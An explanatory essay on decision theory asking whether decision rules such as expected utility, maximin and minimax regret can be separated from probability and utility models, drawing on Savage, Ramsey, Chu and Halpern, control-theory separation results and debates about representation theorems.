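# Whether decision rules can be separated from probability and value models in decision-making systems

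## Beliefs, values and decision rules, and four things "separable" can mean

Decision theory is the study of how people, organisations and machines choose, and ought to choose, between options when they are unsure what will follow. The usual description of a decision-maker has three parts. A probability model represents the decision-maker's beliefs about how likely things are. A value model, or utility function, represents what the decision-maker wants by assigning higher numbers to better results. A decision rule uses both models to select an option.

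Theorists disagree about how separable the decision rule is from beliefs and values. Some treat it as a component that one can choose, replace or inspect by itself. Others argue that probabilities and utilities have no meaning until one specifies the rule that uses them. Still others take a middle position, that one can write down the three parts separately but cannot combine them freely. Theorists disagree partly because "separable" covers several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

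### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is an option open to the decision-maker, a state is a way the world might be, and an outcome is what results when a given act meets a given state. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who can walk or take the bus to an appointment. They will arrive a little late if they walk, whatever the traffic, while the bus will get them there early if traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. The two acts and two states form a table of four cells, each containing an outcome. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave the field this framework, defined an act as a function from states to outcomes, so two acts with the same results in every state count as one.

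The framework itself already separates beliefs from desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that Savage's states are the things the decision-maker has beliefs about, and his outcomes are the things it has desires about. According to Bradley, this separation requires two conditions. First, the choice of act must not influence which state obtains, because otherwise the same probabilities could not be used for every act. Second, an outcome must be equally desirable whichever state it occurs in, and however likely the decision-maker thinks that state is. Ken Binmore calls this Aesop's principle, presumably after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Bradley's bus table violates the second condition, because paying for a ticket is a trivial expense in an ordinary month but a serious one in a month with a medical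 emergency.

Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part II* defines a decision situation as the acts, states and outcomes, which are the objective part of a decision. Adding the decision-maker's utilities, and its beliefs where the rule needs them, gives a decision problem. A decision rule is a function that maps decision problems to rankings of acts. This definition makes the rule mathematically separate from beliefs and utilities, but it may still be impossible to separate them in a person or a machine.

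### Three rules and one table

Let u(a, s) be the utility of the outcome that act a yields in state s, and let P(s) be the probability of s. Expected utility scores an act by the average of its utilities, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = sum over all states s of P(s) × u(a, s)

The act with the highest score is best. Maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, scores an act by its worst result:

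worst(a) = minimum over all states s of u(a, s)

Again the highest score wins. Minimax regret, which Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, traces to a paper by Savage of 1951, compares each result with the best that any available act would have yielded in the same state:

regret(a, s) = (maximum over all available acts b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s)

The minimax regret rule scores each act by its largest regret in any state and selects the act with the lowest score. Decision theorists call the set of available acts the menu.

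Suppose there are two states, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and three acts. The entries under the states are utilities.

| Act | State 1 (0.9) | State 2 (0.1) | Expected utility | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **9.0** | 0 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 | **3** |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **6** | 4 |

Expected utility favours A, because A does well in the likely state. Maximin favours C, which never yields less than 6. Minimax regret favours B. The best available result is 10 in state 1 and 6 in state 2, so A falls short by 0 and 6, B by 3 and 1, and C by 4 and 0, and B has the smallest worst shortfall. The three rules lead to different acts even though the beliefs and values are the same.

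### What each rule uses

The rules also differ in how much of the two models they use. Swapping the probabilities, so that state 1 has 0.1 and state 2 has 0.9, changes the expected utility choice from A to C (the scores become 1.0, 5.2 and 6.0). The maximin and minimax regret choices stay the same, because neither formula contains a probability. Chu and Halpern therefore class both as rules that need no representation of belief.

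Decision rules also differ in how they use utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather, while going without is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so carrying it has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Expected utility therefore requires utilities whose differences are meaningful, as differences in temperature are. Minimax regret does too, because it compares differences between utilities. Maximin uses only the order, so it favors carrying the umbrella under both sets of numbers.

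Minimax regret depends on the menu of available acts, which appears in neither model. Suppose we add to the table an act D that pays 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. The best available result in state 2 rises from 6 to 10, the largest regrets of A, B, C and D become 10, 5, 4 and 10, and the rule now picks C instead of B. Adding D, which the rule does not pick, has changed the choice between two other acts. No single ranking of the acts yields B from the short menu and C from the long one. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) discusses a similar case, in which a player who is indifferent between three actions comes to prefer one of the remaining two when the third is removed. They conclude that such a player must be described by a choice function, which lists the acceptable acts for every menu, instead of a preference order.

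Adding an act that is worse than some existing act in every state does not have this effect. It cannot raise the best available result in any state, so the regrets of the existing acts stay the same. In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2015) consider this a weakness in minimax regret as an account of how people choose. They cite an experiment in which 36% of 106 people took a good pen over $6 in cash. When another 115 people also had the option of a worse pen, 46% took the good one. Gulko and Leung's own rule, which measures how far an act stays above the worst available result in each state, can reproduce this shift.

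Even "the menu" can be interpreted in more than one way. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether it should include options that the decision-maker has already given up. In their example of a student with an exam in two days, the answer determines whether the student puts off studying. Bonanno notes that the standard rule also assumes that the decision-maker will find out afterwards which state was true. In his example with three acts, the favoured act changes if the decision-maker will learn only its own payoff, because one cannot regret missing something one never hears about. A full specification of minimax regret therefore includes a value model, a menu and an assumption about what the decision-maker will later learn, so supplying only beliefs and values is not enough.

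### Four senses of "separable"

Four questions hide in the claim that decision rules are, or are not, separable from the models they use.

1. Can the rule change while the probability model and the value model stay fixed?
2. Can an observer recover the three parts from the decision-maker's choices?
3. Can a model built without knowledge of the rule serve any rule?
4. Do the demands of rationality on one part constrain the others?

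The answers may differ. (In the fourth case it is a "no" that favours separability.)

The table of A, B and C seems to show clearly that the rule can be changed on its own (sense 1). In Gulko and Leung's table of four acts, four rules applied to the same utilities each favour a different act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), similarly divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them. It treats most rival theories as replacing or extending one of the three.

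The doubt about this concerns how the 10 in the table was obtained. A common way to measure utility uses lotteries. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and that you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up your utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. But this inference assumes that you rank lotteries by expected utility. Somebody who follows maximin would rate any lottery with some chance of Amsterdam as no better than Amsterdam, so they would never be indifferent between Bangkok and such a lottery. Changing the rule while keeping the utilities fixed is therefore questionable if utilities are defined only by this kind of measurement, but fine if they measure something independent of it, such as strength of desire.

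Recovering the parts from choices (sense 2) is harder than changing the rule. Someone who takes B may be minimising regret, or may equally be maximising expected utility with a probability for state 1 between 0.5 and 0.625, the range in which B has the highest expected utility. More observations would help. If act D is also available, the person who minimises regret switches to C, while the person who maximises expected utility stays with B.

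A change in beliefs can also be offset by a change in values, and observing more choices of the same kind will not reveal it. If the probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, and every utility in state 1 is multiplied by nine, the three expected utilities become 45, 34 and 30. These are five times the old scores, so the ranking is identical. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) warns more generally that beliefs and utilities may become confounded when both are subjective, since a high value can come from thinking a state likely or from caring a lot about what happens in it. Aesop's principle rules out the second explanation by assumption. An observer who doubts that assumption needs another kind of evidence.

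Researchers who split choices into parts tend to fix the rule first. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to large language models, divides choice behaviour into beliefs, utilities and a "sensitivity", meaning the strength of the disposition to choose the act with the highest expected utility. It acknowledges that other rules would organise the same data differently. Chu and Halpern's distinction between representing a ranking and representing another rule helps explain why. A rule can represent a ranking if it returns that ranking for some set of beliefs and values, which is an easy condition to meet. To represent another rule, it must return the same rankings as that rule on every problem to which that rule applies, with tastes and beliefs held fixed. Choices made from one set of beliefs and values are evidence only about whether a rule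 can represent a ranking. Representation theorems, which derive probabilities and utilities from preferences, also start from a particular rule.

Sense 3, whether a model can serve rules its builder did not have in mind, matters to anyone who makes forecasts for others. If a forecaster reports only that state 1 is more likely than state 2, a user of maximin has more than they need, but a user of expected utility cannot choose between A and B without a number. A probability of 0.9 for state 1 would be enough for that user, but not for a user of maxmin expected utility, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. This rule favours A if the probability of state 1 ranges from 0.85 to 0.95, and C if it ranges from 0.4 to 1. In Chu and Halpern's terms, every rule has a domain, a class of decision problems it applies to, and it cannot use a model outside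 that domain.

Bradley's remarks on how to frame a decision suggest why a builder cannot realistically put everything into the model for an agent with limited time and information. A good representation leaves out whatever the choice is not sensitive to, such as the probability of a dust storm on Mars when the question is whether to take an umbrella. But what the choice is sensitive to depends partly on the decision rule. If rain is possible, its probability is also irrelevant to an agent that follows maximin.

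Sense 4 is about rationality, and its best-known results concern choices made over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility cites Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will over time be either inconsistent or moved by something besides consequences. Halpern and Leung report a more permissive result, due to Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, that someone who follows maxmin expected utility never reverses an earlier preference if their set of probability distributions meets a structural condition called rectangularity. Choosing that rule and requiring consistency then limits which beliefs one may hold, and Halpern and Leung add that real beliefs often fail the condition. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to other parts of decision theory. It treats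 the scoring of gambles, the way one supposes an act to be chosen, and the relation between earlier and later choices as separate axes, and calls them "provably entangled".

An engineer can still install maximin in a machine with any beliefs, which is all that sense 1 requires. Hammond's proof raises doubt about whether the machine, having made a plan, will still prefer it when the time comes to carry it out.

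## The view that the decision rule is a separate part

Decision analysts, who help people with hard choices such as whether to have heart surgery, already treat the decision rule as a separate part. They record what the client can do, knows and wants, which Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, calls the client's alternatives, beliefs and preferences. The rule, which for Heckerman is expected utility, then turns these into a recommendation.

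Heckerman used this division in Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists identify diseases of the lymph nodes. An expert supplied the probability model, which linked more than 60 diseases to more than 100 findings. A separate utility model described how a typical patient would value each combination of true disease and diagnosis. Heckerman noticed that the utility model hardly affected the program's advice on which finding to check next, but had some effect on which diagnosis the program would recommend. Patients differ in what they want, so he did not let Pathfinder choose a diagnosis while several diseases were still possible. He hoped that pathologists would report their uncertainty as probabilities, and that doctors and patients would then decide on treatment together.

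People with different values could use Pathfinder's probability model, much as machine-learning researchers now try to train one predictor that works for many loss functions. Pathfinder is weaker evidence that people with different decision rules could use the same model, because Heckerman thought everyone should maximise expected utility.

### Measuring belief without bets

The lottery method of measuring utility works only for people who rank lotteries by expected utility. Measuring belief through bets has a similar drawback, because how people bet depends on their decision rule as well as their beliefs. The statistician Morris DeGroot avoided this problem in his 1970 textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions*. He started from the relation "at least as likely as" between events, which he treated as a judgement independent of preference. For example, you can think rain at least as likely as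 snow tomorrow without being offered a prize on either.

Such comparisons can be turned into numbers using a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a dial. If you think rain is as likely as the pointer stopping in the first 30% of the dial, your probability for rain is 0.3. DeGroot proved that if your comparisons meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, exactly one probability function agrees with all of them. The procedure involves no utilities or decision rule, so someone who follows maximin can have a probability of 0.3 for rain even though their rule doesn't use it.

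Heckerman prefers a proof by the physicist Richard Cox, which also doesn't rely on bets. Cox assumed that a real number measures how strongly a person believes something. He also assumed that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in B and belief in A given B. Given a few further conditions, these numbers can always be rescaled to obey the laws of probability.

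Economists are often wary of beliefs that people merely report, because they want to know which beliefs people are ready to act on. Both approaches also cover only belief, which is a bigger limitation. Heckerman still measures utility with lotteries. So these arguments separate only the probability model from the decision rule, not the value model.

### Beliefs and desires as states of mind

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make an argument that covers desires too. A typical representation theorem proves that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, then expected utility reproduces them with only one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of scale for utility). Many theorists take these functions to be the person's beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem shows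 only that one can describe the person this way. One can also describe a cash machine as a human bank teller, so the possibility of a description does not show that it is true.

Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would put her there, yet he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, because preferences are its only input. If this story makes sense, beliefs and values can change while preferences stay fixed, provided the rule connecting them changes too.

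Meacham and Weisberg consider the objection that such a Holmes is impossible because a person's preferences settle what they believe and desire. They reply that this is either a claim about psychology or a definition. As a claim about psychology, it fits people's behavior poorly. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Some people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. One could defend expected utility theory by counting the thrill of a bargain as part of utility. But if utility includes every impulse and bias, it is just whatever remains of preference after accounting for belief.

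If "utility" just means the number that the theorem assigns, the claim is true by definition, but the advice to maximise expected utility cannot help anyone. People whose preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions maximise expected utility automatically, and people whose preferences break the conditions have no utilities to maximise.

A person's preferences also don't determine which numbers describe their beliefs. Suppose we replace every probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so that 0, 0.5 and 0.9 become −1, 0 and 8. The new numbers put events in the same order, and they fit the same preferences if we change the decision rule to match. The philosopher Lyle Zynda concludes that both sets of numbers describe the same state of mind, and that only the order is real. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. You would choose instantly between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and on George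 W. Bush being an alien, but you would take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being aliens. A natural explanation is that the difference in confidence is much larger in the first case, but an order contains no information about the size of differences.

These arguments are persuasive against anyone who identifies beliefs and desires with the output of a theorem, but they do less to show that people really have three distinct parts. Meacham and Weisberg themselves think that psychologists have serious work to do before we can be sure that numerical degrees of belief and utility are viable.

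### A formula for almost any rule

If the rule is a separate part, it should be possible to describe how it combines beliefs and values without saying what those beliefs and values are. Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part I* proposes a framework for this, called generalised expected utility, which relaxes the requirements on each component of the ordinary expected utility formula.

A plausibility measure replaces the probabilities. It assigns a degree of plausibility to every set of states, and the degrees can be numbers, lists of numbers or labels such as "unlikely" and "very likely". The empty set must have the lowest degree and the set of all states the highest, and a set can never be less plausible than one of its subsets. Utilities can also be labels, such as "terrible" and "terrific". An operation ⊗ replaces multiplication, an operation ⊕ replaces addition, and a further relation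 ranks the resulting totals. The value of an act a is then

GEU(a) = ⊕ over all utility levels x of Pl(states where a yields x) ⊗ x

The operations have to meet only a few conditions. The order and grouping of the terms in ⊕ must make no difference, combining certainty with x must give x, and the ranking of totals must agree with the ranking of utilities. The familiar rules all fit:

| Rule | Plausibility p of a set of states | p ⊗ x | ⊕ | Better total |
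|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Its probability | p × x | Sum | Larger |
| Maximin | 1, or 0 for the empty set | x if p = 1 | Minimum | Larger |
| Minimax regret | e^(m − M) | x − log p | Minimum | Larger |
| Maxmin expected utility | List of its probabilities under each distribution | Each entry × x | Sum of each entry | Larger lowest entry |

In the row for minimax regret, m is the best utility that any available act yields in that set of states, and M is the best that any act yields in any state. Act B from the earlier table yields 7 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. The best available utilities in the two states are 10 and 6, so state 1 has plausibility e^0 = 1 and state 2 has plausibility e^(−4). The two terms for B are 7 and 5 + 4 = 9, and its score is the smaller, 7. The same calculation gives 4 for A and 6 for C. Each score is 10 minus the act's largest regret, so B ranks first,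 as minimax regret requires.

In the second part of their work, Chu and Halpern ask which decision rules this formula can imitate on every problem without altering tastes or beliefs. They prove that this is possible exactly when the rule meets two conditions:

- The rule respects utility. If two acts each yield the same utility in every state, it ranks them by that utility.
- The rule is uniform. It treats two acts alike if they have the same description in terms of tastes and beliefs. For a rule without beliefs, the description is the utility in each state. For a rule with beliefs, it is the plausibility of each utility level.

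Uniformity captures much of what people mean by a separate rule. A uniform rule with beliefs can use nothing about an act except its utility levels and how plausible they are.

Choquet expected utility, a well-known rule for degrees of belief that need not add up like probabilities, is not uniform. It starts with an act's lowest utility and adds each increase to the next utility level, multiplied by the degree of belief that the act will yield at least that level. Suppose act F yields utilities of 1, 2 and 3 in states 1, 2 and 3, and act G yields 3, 2 and 1. The decision-maker is sure that the true state is 1 or 2, but has no evidence for either one in particular. Any set of states that contains both 1 and 2 gets belief 1, and every other set gets belief 0.

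Choquet(F) = 1 + Bel(state 2 or 3) × 1 + Bel(state 3) × 1 = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1

Choquet(G) = 1 + Bel(state 1 or 2) × 1 + Bel(state 1) × 1 = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2

The rule prefers G. But under both acts, each of the utilities 1, 2 and 3 occurs in a single state, and every single state has belief 0. The two acts therefore have the same description, so the generalised formula must give them the same value. The Choquet rule depends on the belief in getting at least 2, which one cannot work out from the beliefs in getting exactly 2 and exactly 3. With ordinary probabilities, one could add them.

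Chu and Halpern then allow a looser kind of imitation, called an ordinal representation, which may change the utilities and degrees of belief as long as it preserves their order. They label each degree of belief with the set of states it belongs to, so that state 1 and state 3 have different labels of equal rank. The formula can then distinguish F from G. Almost every rule, including Choquet expected utility, has an ordinal representation. The rule need only rank acts that have the same outcome in every state by the utility of that outcome.

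Whether a rule passes the stricter test also depends on how we write down the beliefs. Suppose we replace the degrees of belief above with the set of all probability distributions that assign zero probability to state 3. Maxmin expected utility then gives F a score of 1 and G a score of 2, as the Choquet rule does, and passes the test. Chu and Halpern attribute this to the fact that the set of distributions and the original degrees represent related but different beliefs.

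### How much of the rule is in the input

Generalised expected utility expresses almost every decision rule with one formula, but it does so by moving part of each rule into the decision problem, which weakens its support for separability. The problem supplies ⊗, ⊕ and the ranking of totals, along with the beliefs and utilities. Maxmin expected utility, for example, is cautious because it ranks totals by their lowest entry, and that ranking is part of the input. Chu and Halpern acknowledge that, by their own definition, generalised expected utility would not count as a decision rule if the problem contained only beliefs and utilities.

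In the proof of the theorem, Chu and Halpern imitate a rule that uses beliefs by letting ⊗ pair a plausibility with a utility and ⊕ collect the pairs into a set. The "expected utility" of an act is then the set of its utility levels and their plausibilities, without any averaging. They rank these sets by checking how the original rule ranks the acts. The formula can imitate any suitable rule because its input already includes that rule's ranking of acts.

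Minimax regret shows a different problem. In the example, state 2 has a plausibility of e^(−4), or about 0.02. This number is low because no available act yields more than 6 in that state, whether or not anyone thinks the state is unlikely. If we add act D, which yields 10 in state 2, the state's plausibility rises to 1. So this "plausibility" depends on the utilities and the available acts, and is not a belief in any ordinary sense. The framework permits this because minimax regret uses no beliefs that the imitation's plausibilities would have to match.

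Chu and Halpern expect the objection that their formula is too general to guide anyone, and they call its generality "a feature, not a bug". They want a common language for decision rules, and they show that each of Savage's conditions on preferences corresponds to a condition on the formula's ingredients. Someone designing a software agent could start with the general formula and add only the conditions that the agent should satisfy.

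A defender of separability can also reply that the operations are still distinct from the beliefs and utilities, even if all three are part of the input. One can change ⊗, ⊕ and the ranking of totals without changing the plausibility measure or the utility function. The framework therefore does separate what a decision-maker believes from how it uses those beliefs. (The philosopher James Joyce makes a related separation when he keeps one formula for expected utility and varies how one supposes that an act is chosen.) This reply seems right, but Chu and Halpern assume from the start that tastes and beliefs exist independently of the rule, so their theorem cannot be evidence for this. The theorem does provide a precise test of whether a rule uses anything besides tastes and beliefs.

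### Estimate first, then act

The clearest proved case of separation comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as ships and rockets. According to the separation theorem, a controller that cannot observe the state of its system directly can sometimes do no better than to estimate the state and then act as if the estimate were certain. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, set out the standard conditions, which give linear-quadratic-Gaussian control its name:

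- The system is linear. The state and the control affect later states in fixed proportions, and the measurements depend on the state in the same way.
- The cost is quadratic. It adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort, and the controller minimises the expected total.
- The random disturbances and measurement errors are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell curve.

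A single step shows why squares matter. Suppose a ship is off course by x degrees, the autopilot can turn it by u degrees, and the cost is the square of the remaining error. If x̂ is the mean of x given the measurements, the expected cost is

E[(x + u)²] = (x̂ + u)² + Var(x)

The autopilot can affect only the first term, which it reduces to zero by setting u = −x̂. Uncertainty about x raises the cost but does not change the best action.

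The argument for a system that runs over time is similar. Let Kx be the best control for a controller that knows the state x. Georgiou and Lindquist show that the total cost consists of a part that no control can change and a penalty for departing from Kx. A controller that has only the estimate x̂ faces an expected penalty which, for a single variable and leaving out a constant weight, is

E[(u − Kx)²] = E[(u − Kx̂)²] + K² × E[(x − x̂)²]

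There is no cross term because the estimation error averages to zero whatever the measurements were. If the control cannot change the size of the error, the best choice is u = Kx̂. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the last term as unavoidable estimation uncertainty. The Kalman filter, which produces the estimate, and the calculation of K both use the dynamics, but only the filter uses the noise and only the calculation of K uses the costs. Two engineers could therefore design the two halves independently.

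Georgiou and Lindquist point out that early proofs often assumed without argument that the control cannot change the size of the error. In continuous time, justifying this assumption requires proving that a nonlinear controller cannot extract extra information from the measurements. They also show that, for a suitable class of controllers, separation still holds when the noise is non-Gaussian and includes sudden jumps, provided that the exact conditional mean replaces the Kalman estimate.

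The theorem separates beliefs from values, so an engineer can change how heavily the cost penalises rudder movements and keep the same filter. But it assumes throughout that the decision rule is to minimise expected cost. Suppose the ship's error is 4 degrees with probability 3/4 and 8 degrees with probability 1/4. Minimising expected squared error means turning the ship back by the mean, 5 degrees. Minimising the worst squared error means turning it back by 6 degrees, halfway between 4 and 8. An estimator that passes on only the mean leaves out the two possible errors, which are needed to calculate the second correction. Certainty equivalence is therefore strong evidence that one can build the estimator without knowing the exact costs, but not that one can build it without knowing the decision rule.

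### When acting changes what the controller learns

Separation can also fail under the original rule. The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain system must both steer the system and probe it to learn how to steer it better, which he called dual control. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives an example in which a sensor becomes less accurate as the system moves away from zero. The variance of the sensor's noise is 1 if the system stays at 0 and 5 if it moves to 2, so a measurement yields about three times as much information at 0 as at 2. Corva compares choosing the more informative position to walking closer to a sign to read it. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) notes that a controller in such a situation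 must weigh immediate costs against information.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study an even simpler model. The controller chooses an input u and observes

y = θu + e

where θ is an unknown constant and e is noise with variance 1. An input of 0 teaches the controller nothing, because the observation is then pure noise. If the controller's belief about θ has variance P before the observation, it has variance P/(1 + Pu²) afterwards.

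Suppose there are two rounds, the cost in each is (u − θ)², and the controller observes y but not the cost. Its initial estimate of θ has mean 0 and variance 4. Under certainty equivalence, it chooses u = 0. The expected cost in the first round is 4, the controller learns nothing, and the expected cost in the second round is again 4, for a total of 8. If it chooses u = 1, the expected cost in the first round is 1 + 4 = 5. The variance falls to 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, which is the expected cost of the second round when the controller uses its new estimate. The total is 5.8. Acting as if the estimate were certain is therefore worse here, even though the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic.

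Certainty equivalence can be optimal even when actions affect learning. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, in linear-quadratic problems, it is optimal exactly when the control has no effect on the estimation error. Wang and colleagues report that Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a mistake in half of this argument and gave a counterexample. The absence of an effect is sufficient for certainty equivalence, but not necessary. In Wang and colleagues' model, whether certainty equivalence is optimal for a single decision depends on whether the input changes expected future costs. For example, if the future cost is θ² and no later action can reduce it, information about θ is worthless and certainty equivalence is still optimal. Wang and colleagues prove that the input leaves expected future costs unchanged exactly when those costs, as a function of the mean and variance of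 the belief, satisfy a heat equation.

Certainty equivalence can also fail for unrelated reasons. Corva mentions Hans Witsenhausen's example, in which two controllers act on different information and cannot share it.

A designer can keep the probability model and the decision rule separate even in dual control. In Wang and colleagues' model, the rule of minimising expected total cost still works if it takes into account the belief's mean and variance and how each input would change them. The formula for updating the belief contains no costs. But the controller's final belief depends on how it weights the costs of the two rounds. If only the first round counts, it chooses 0 and gets no information about θ. If both count equally, its best input is about 0.87 (or −0.87), which cuts the variance from 4 to 1.

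## The view that probabilities and utilities exist only relative to a rule

Engineers who build a controller write down its beliefs, so they never have to infer them. Economists and philosophers who study people mostly have to infer beliefs and desires from preferences, and they can turn preferences into numbers only by assuming a decision rule. Some of them think the numbers only represent preferences under that rule. The philosopher Patrick Maher describes probabilities and utilities as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, calls this position constructivism. Realists think that degrees of belief are psychological quantities that help to cause preferences.

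If constructivists are right, it makes no sense to keep a person's beliefs and values fixed while changing their decision rule, because those beliefs and values would not exist without the rule.

### How preferences become numbers

In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to measure both belief and desire. The first step is to find a proposition that a person considers equally likely to be true or false. Suppose someone prefers prize X to prize Y and can choose between two gambles on a proposition N, which they don't care about for its own sake. One gamble yields X if N is true and Y if it is false, and the other yields the reverse. If the person maximises expected utility and is indifferent between the gambles, N must have a probability of 1/2 for them, because with any other probability they would prefer the gamble that yields X in the more likely case.

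Once we have N, we can use it to measure utility. If the person is indifferent between prize Z for certain and a gamble that yields X or Y depending on N, the utility of Z is halfway between the utilities of X and Y. Repeating this gives a scale as fine as we like, which we can then use to measure the person's other beliefs. Suppose X is worth 10, Y is worth 0 and some prize W is worth 3. If the person is indifferent between W for certain and a gamble that yields X if it rains and Y if it doesn't, their probability for rain is 0.3, because 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

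Ramsey needed propositions like N that people are neutral about, though *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott, 2017) proves a theorem that doesn't need them. The dependence on expected utility is harder to remove. Someone who follows maximin is indifferent between the two opening gambles whatever N is, because Y is the worst result of both. Ramsey's test would therefore assign this person a probability of 1/2 for rain, for an earthquake and for winning the lottery.

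Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences among all possible acts, including imaginary ones. Savage counts event E as more likely than event F if the person would rather stake a prize on E than on F. One of his axioms requires this preference to be the same for every prize. Another lets us divide the states into ever smaller events, which we can use to measure the probability of rain much as we would use DeGroot's dial. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms maximises expected utility with exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of scale, one utility function.

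Savage's axioms mention only preferences, and expected utility is supposed to follow from them. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the axiom about prizes is hard to explain without already assuming expected utility. The axiom treats indifference about where to stake a prize as showing that two events are equally likely. The natural explanation is that the value of a gamble is the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we need the theory's conclusion to make sense of one of its axioms.

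Savage's "exactly one" also depends on assuming that the rule multiplies probabilities by utilities and adds up the results, and that a prize has the same utility in every state. If we drop either assumption, other probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences.

### Other beliefs under another rule

Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, drops the assumption about multiplying and adding. He replaces every probability p with 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. These numbers break the laws of probability, because the belief that one of two incompatible events will happen is now the sum of the two beliefs minus 1. But a different rule gives the same preferences. Let c(s) = 9P(s) + 1, and score act a by

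sum over all states s of (c(s) × u(a, s) − u(a, s))

In the table of acts A, B and C, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become beliefs of 9.1 and 1.9. The three acts score 81, 61.2 and 54, nine times their expected utilities, so the ranking is the same.

Elliott gives an example that looks even less like probability. The degree of belief is 10^p, and the rule raises each belief to the power of the utility in that state and multiplies the results. The beliefs are about 7.9 and 1.3, and the scores are 10^9, 10^6.8 and 10^6. A again comes first and C last.

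Zynda concludes that preferences of the right kind show that a person's beliefs obey the laws of probability only if one also assumes expected utility. This is a good objection to using Savage's theorem to prove that rational beliefs are probabilities.

It is a weaker argument for constructivism, because Elliott can explain the new numbers as a change of notation. Rods of 2 and 3 metres laid end to end make 5 metres. If we instead measured each rod by 10 to the power of its length in metres, the rods would measure 100 and 1,000 and the combined rod 100,000, so we would have to multiply where we used to add. We would also have to rewrite physical laws such as Hooke's law, by which the force needed to stretch a spring is a constant k times the stretch. A stretch of zero would measure 10^0 = 1 on the new scale, so the old formula would wrongly give a force of k for an unstretched spring. Having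 to change the formula wouldn't show that springs have no length until we choose one.

Philosophers usually take Zynda to mean that only the order of a person's beliefs is real, though Elliott notes that Zynda never says only order matters. The argument for this view is that the different notations share only order. But the lengths of two rods really do add up when we lay them end to end, even though the two length scales do not share addition. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that we can ask what a number means only after fixing the format. So Zynda's example shows that the numbers depend on the rule, but not that the beliefs do.

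### Two factors of one product

Dropping the assumption about prizes causes more trouble. Both of the resulting descriptions use genuine probabilities and expected utility, so a change of notation cannot explain the difference between them.

Let p_i be the probability of state i, and U_i the utility of an act's outcome in that state. Choose any other probabilities q_i, as long as q_i is above zero wherever p_i is. Then replace each utility U_i with p_i U_i / q_i. The expected utility of the act becomes

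sum of q_i × (p_i U_i / q_i) = sum of p_i U_i

The q_i cancel, so every act keeps its old score and no choice changes. The example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, in which multiplying one state's utilities by nine hid a change of belief, is a special case. An observer can infer only the product of probability and utility in each state from preferences, just as someone given the number 12 cannot tell whether it came from multiplying 3 by 4 or 2 by 6.

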